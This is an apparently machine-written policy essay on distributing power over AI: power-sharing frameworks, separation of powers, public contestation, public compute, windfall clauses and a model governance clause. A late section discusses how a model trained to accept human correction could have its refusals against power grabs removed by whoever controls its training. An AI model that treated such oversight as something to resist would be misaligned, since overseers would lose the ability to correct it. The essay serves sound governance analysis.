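A framework can spread authority more widely instead of giving one government body a veto. Danielle Allen, a political theorist at Harvard, and colleagues defend this in general terms in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025). Their "power-sharing liberalism" treats people's right to take part in public decisions as no less basic than their private freedoms. A company that owned the whole economy would therefore fail this standard even if it reliably paid everyone a generous income. Allen and colleagues want governments to manage risks and also invest in public goods, skilled officials and democracy. Their argument gives a clear reason to share power but doesn't specify who should give up which powers.

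*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. It need not be conscious, just as courts treat a company as an actor without supposing that it has a mind. The paper lists ways each of the four can check the others. For example, a state can restrain companies through competition law, taxes and its own purchasing, while companies can influence the state through lobbying and by owning the computing infrastructure it relies on.

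Some remedies spread authority out. For example, communities could veto a local AI system after an impact assessment, and permission for AI to make certain decisions would lapse unless somebody renewed it. Others centralise authority, such as an oversight body that can demand documents, or a ban on AI decisions in criminal sentencing.

The expiry date is probably the easiest of these to adopt. Governments tend to keep emergency powers after an emergency ends. With an expiry date, an official who wants to keep using a system has to ask for permission and give reasons. This could still fail if renewal became routine.

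Counting AI as a separate actor in a record of who holds power could hide the AI's owner. For example, if one company owns the system that ranks patients in twenty hospitals, an entry that lists only the system would leave out the company. But an owner who never questions the system's decisions holds power only formally. An assessor can deal with both problems by always naming the owner and recording how often the owner or anyone else has changed one of the system's decisions.

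In *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, Mann (2026) worries about a single algorithm that defines its own rules, applies them and judges whether the results are acceptable. Mann proposes separating these powers, much as constitutions separate legislatures, governments and courts. For a disability benefit, parliament could set the criteria, the software could apply them and a tribunal could hear appeals. But if one supplier used a different model for each of these tasks, the same company would still control all three.

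Dividing authority creates problems even when the division is real. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticises a consultancy's white paper that recommended at least seven oversight bodies for a company's use of AI, including a governance committee, an ethics board and a reputation response team. A project that had to pass through seven committees in turn, each meeting once a month, would spend about three and a half months waiting for meetings, and any objection could stop it. Committee members may also assume that somebody else has done the careful review, so a bad system could pass all seven with nobody answerable for the mistake.

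This objection is strong against having several bodies review the same question. It applies less to bodies with different jobs, such as a tester who reports the facts, an official who decides and a court that hears appeals, because each has a definite task that outsiders can judge. The article accepts that deliberate friction can be worthwhile in fields such as healthcare and finance.

A framework can also require more people to restart a system than to stop it. If any one of three named officials can halt a dangerous model, but two must agree to restart it, then no single official can keep it running out of carelessness or fear, or restart it out of ambition. Some shutdowns will be false alarms, which may be unacceptable for a hospital system that patients need every hour.

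### Letting the public challenge decisions

Officials who can check one another may still ignore everyone else. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people outside a company need ways to challenge its decisions. They say this requires the ability to organise, somebody other than the original decision maker with authority to act on complaints, and information that the company doesn't control.

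Developers have already tried consulting the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, and Meta has held citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor doubt that exercises like these disperse much power, because the company usually chooses the questions and can reject the answers. They also warn that seeking consensus can hide the exclusion of a minority. A right to challenge a decision lets the challenger, rather than the company, choose the subject.

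Lawsuits are the most familiar form of challenge. Amodei's proposal to keep companies liable for careless harm would preserve them, and a lawsuit could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But courts usually act after the damage is done, and a patient passed over by a hospital's software may never find out. Secret incident reports make this worse, since people can't easily sue over an incident they haven't heard of. A consumer group could bring many patients' cases together so that they share the cost of an expert, but a group that depended on a developer's money might become reluctant to sue that developer.

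Formal rights will not satisfy everyone. Cohen and Suzor mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. People who want to reject a technology rather than just improve it may have little use for an appeals procedure.

Human rights law gives challengers further grounds. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI and human rights, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it, and the council adopted it without a vote. Its 23 operative paragraphs reaffirm that international law applies to the design, development and use of AI, and call on states to deal with harm to human rights. The preamble supports effective remedies and human rights due diligence, in which companies look for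 the harm they may cause and act to prevent it. It also supports technology transfer and access to open models, so that developing countries can participate fully in discussions about AI.

The preamble lists the right to participate in public affairs among the rights that AI may endanger, so the resolution comes closer to addressing power than it would if it covered only privacy and discrimination. The council's resolutions do not bind states, though the treaties behind this one bind those that have ratified them. The resolution may therefore help most in countries whose courts already apply those treaties, but even there it would not change who owns a model. Yuval Shany, who wrote the institute's commentary, welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

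### Sharing computing power and profits

Public computing power would change who holds AI capability. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues support it so that states and citizens do not depend entirely on AI that companies control. SB 53 includes a plan for a Californian version, CalCompute, but the legislature has to fund it first.

A public cluster is unlikely to produce a rival to the frontier developers. If a state bought 10,000 H100 chips, it would have about 0.6% of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But that would be plenty for many independent evaluators, including some of the African projects that could design a test but not run it without help. Public computing power may therefore be more useful for checking the frontier developers than for competing with them.

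Wider access can also spread dangerous capability, and the danger depends partly on whether anybody can withdraw the access. The managers of a public cluster can examine a suspicious project and shut it down, but a developer that has published a model for download cannot recall the copies. Revocable access is safer, but it gives power to whoever can revoke it, so the cluster's managers need published rules and an appeals procedure, just as a regulator with a veto does.

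*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes sharing money instead. A developer that adopts a windfall clause promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an extreme level, measured against the output of the world economy. The promise has a low expected cost, because most companies will never come near that level.

Suppose that world output is $100 trillion, and that a company has promised to give away half of any profit above 1% of that output. If the company makes a profit of $3 trillion, it is $2 trillion over the threshold and has to give away $1 trillion, or about $120 for every person alive. It keeps the other $2 trillion, and its founders lose none of their votes.

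The promise would also be hardest to enforce when it came due. A company with $3 trillion in annual profit might be richer than the government whose courts had to make it pay. It could also keep its reported profits low for years by spending heavily on research. Putting some shares in an independent trust at the start would be safer, since the trust would already own them when the profits arrived. Investors would object to giving up those shares today, which suggests they like the windfall clause partly because it will probably cost them nothing.

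### Limits inside the model

Anthropic has tried to build a limit on power into the model itself. Under the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The aim is for Claude to be able to refuse as the soldiers and officials in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument could. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the person or group gaining it is using a fair process, remains subject to elections, courts or other checks, and is acting openly. The constitution absolutely forbids Claude from helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

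These tests come closer to capturing the idea of domination than anything in the older frameworks. A well-trained model might also refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier. But copies of one model do not provide the same protection as independent people. In the earlier example, 1,000 people who each had a 1% chance of refusing an order were almost certain to stop it. If 1,000 copies of a model either all refuse or all obey, with the same 1% chance of refusal, the order goes through 99% of the time.

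The rule is weakest against its author, Anthropic, which can amend the constitution and train the next model on the new version. The January text covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a customer with a specialised model may not face the same limits. For now, the constitution also prioritises not undermining appropriate human oversight, because a model might have flawed values that people need to correct. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that accepts correction can also lose its refusals if the wrong person controls its training.

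Outsiders could make the rule a stronger check without writing it. An evaluator could test every model version in use, including internal and military ones, for the same refusals. Anthropic could also promise not to change the section on power without an outside body's agreement, which Google did not need when it dropped its pledge on weapons.

### A model clause

A framework for frontier developers could combine several of these ideas in one short clause. The numbers are only starting points.

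A framework could include a clause requiring the developer to keep a dated record of who holds its capability, capital and decision-making power, and of who can remove or overrule each holder. The developer would have to give the full record to the regulator and publish everything except details that would help an attacker. It would have to update the record within 14 days if anyone gained or lost 5% of its shares or votes, if the power to appoint its directors changed hands, or if it started to use a significantly more capable model internally. A named reviewer, appointed by the legislature for a fixed term, could halt the training, internal use or release of a model for up to 30 days by giving written reasons. Neither the developer nor a minister could pay or dismiss the reviewer. The developer could appeal to a court at once, and only the court could extend the halt. Anyone affected by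 the model could ask the court to enforce the clause.

Making one person responsible for the first decision avoids the problem of seven committees, and the 30-day limit keeps that person from becoming too powerful. The clause doesn't cap anyone's holdings, so competition law or a separate statute would have to. A legislature would also have to enact the clause, because a company adopting it voluntarily could not create a reviewer with legal powers or give strangers the right to sue.

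An assessor could test compliance with these questions:

1. Who can order the release of the developer's most capable model, and who could stop that order today?
2. When did anyone last use the power to stop a model, and what happened to the model and to that person afterwards?
3. Who pays the reviewer and the reviewer's staff, and have any of them worked for the developer or applied to?
4. Which changes in ownership, voting rights or internal models have occurred since the last entry in the record?
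5. Which parts of the record are confidential, who decided that, and who outside the company has read them?
6. Which suppliers or investors could cut off the developer's computing power or money, and how much notice must they give?
7. How would a person whom the model had harmed learn of a breach, and could that person afford to go to court?
8. If somebody bought the company tomorrow, which of these answers would change?
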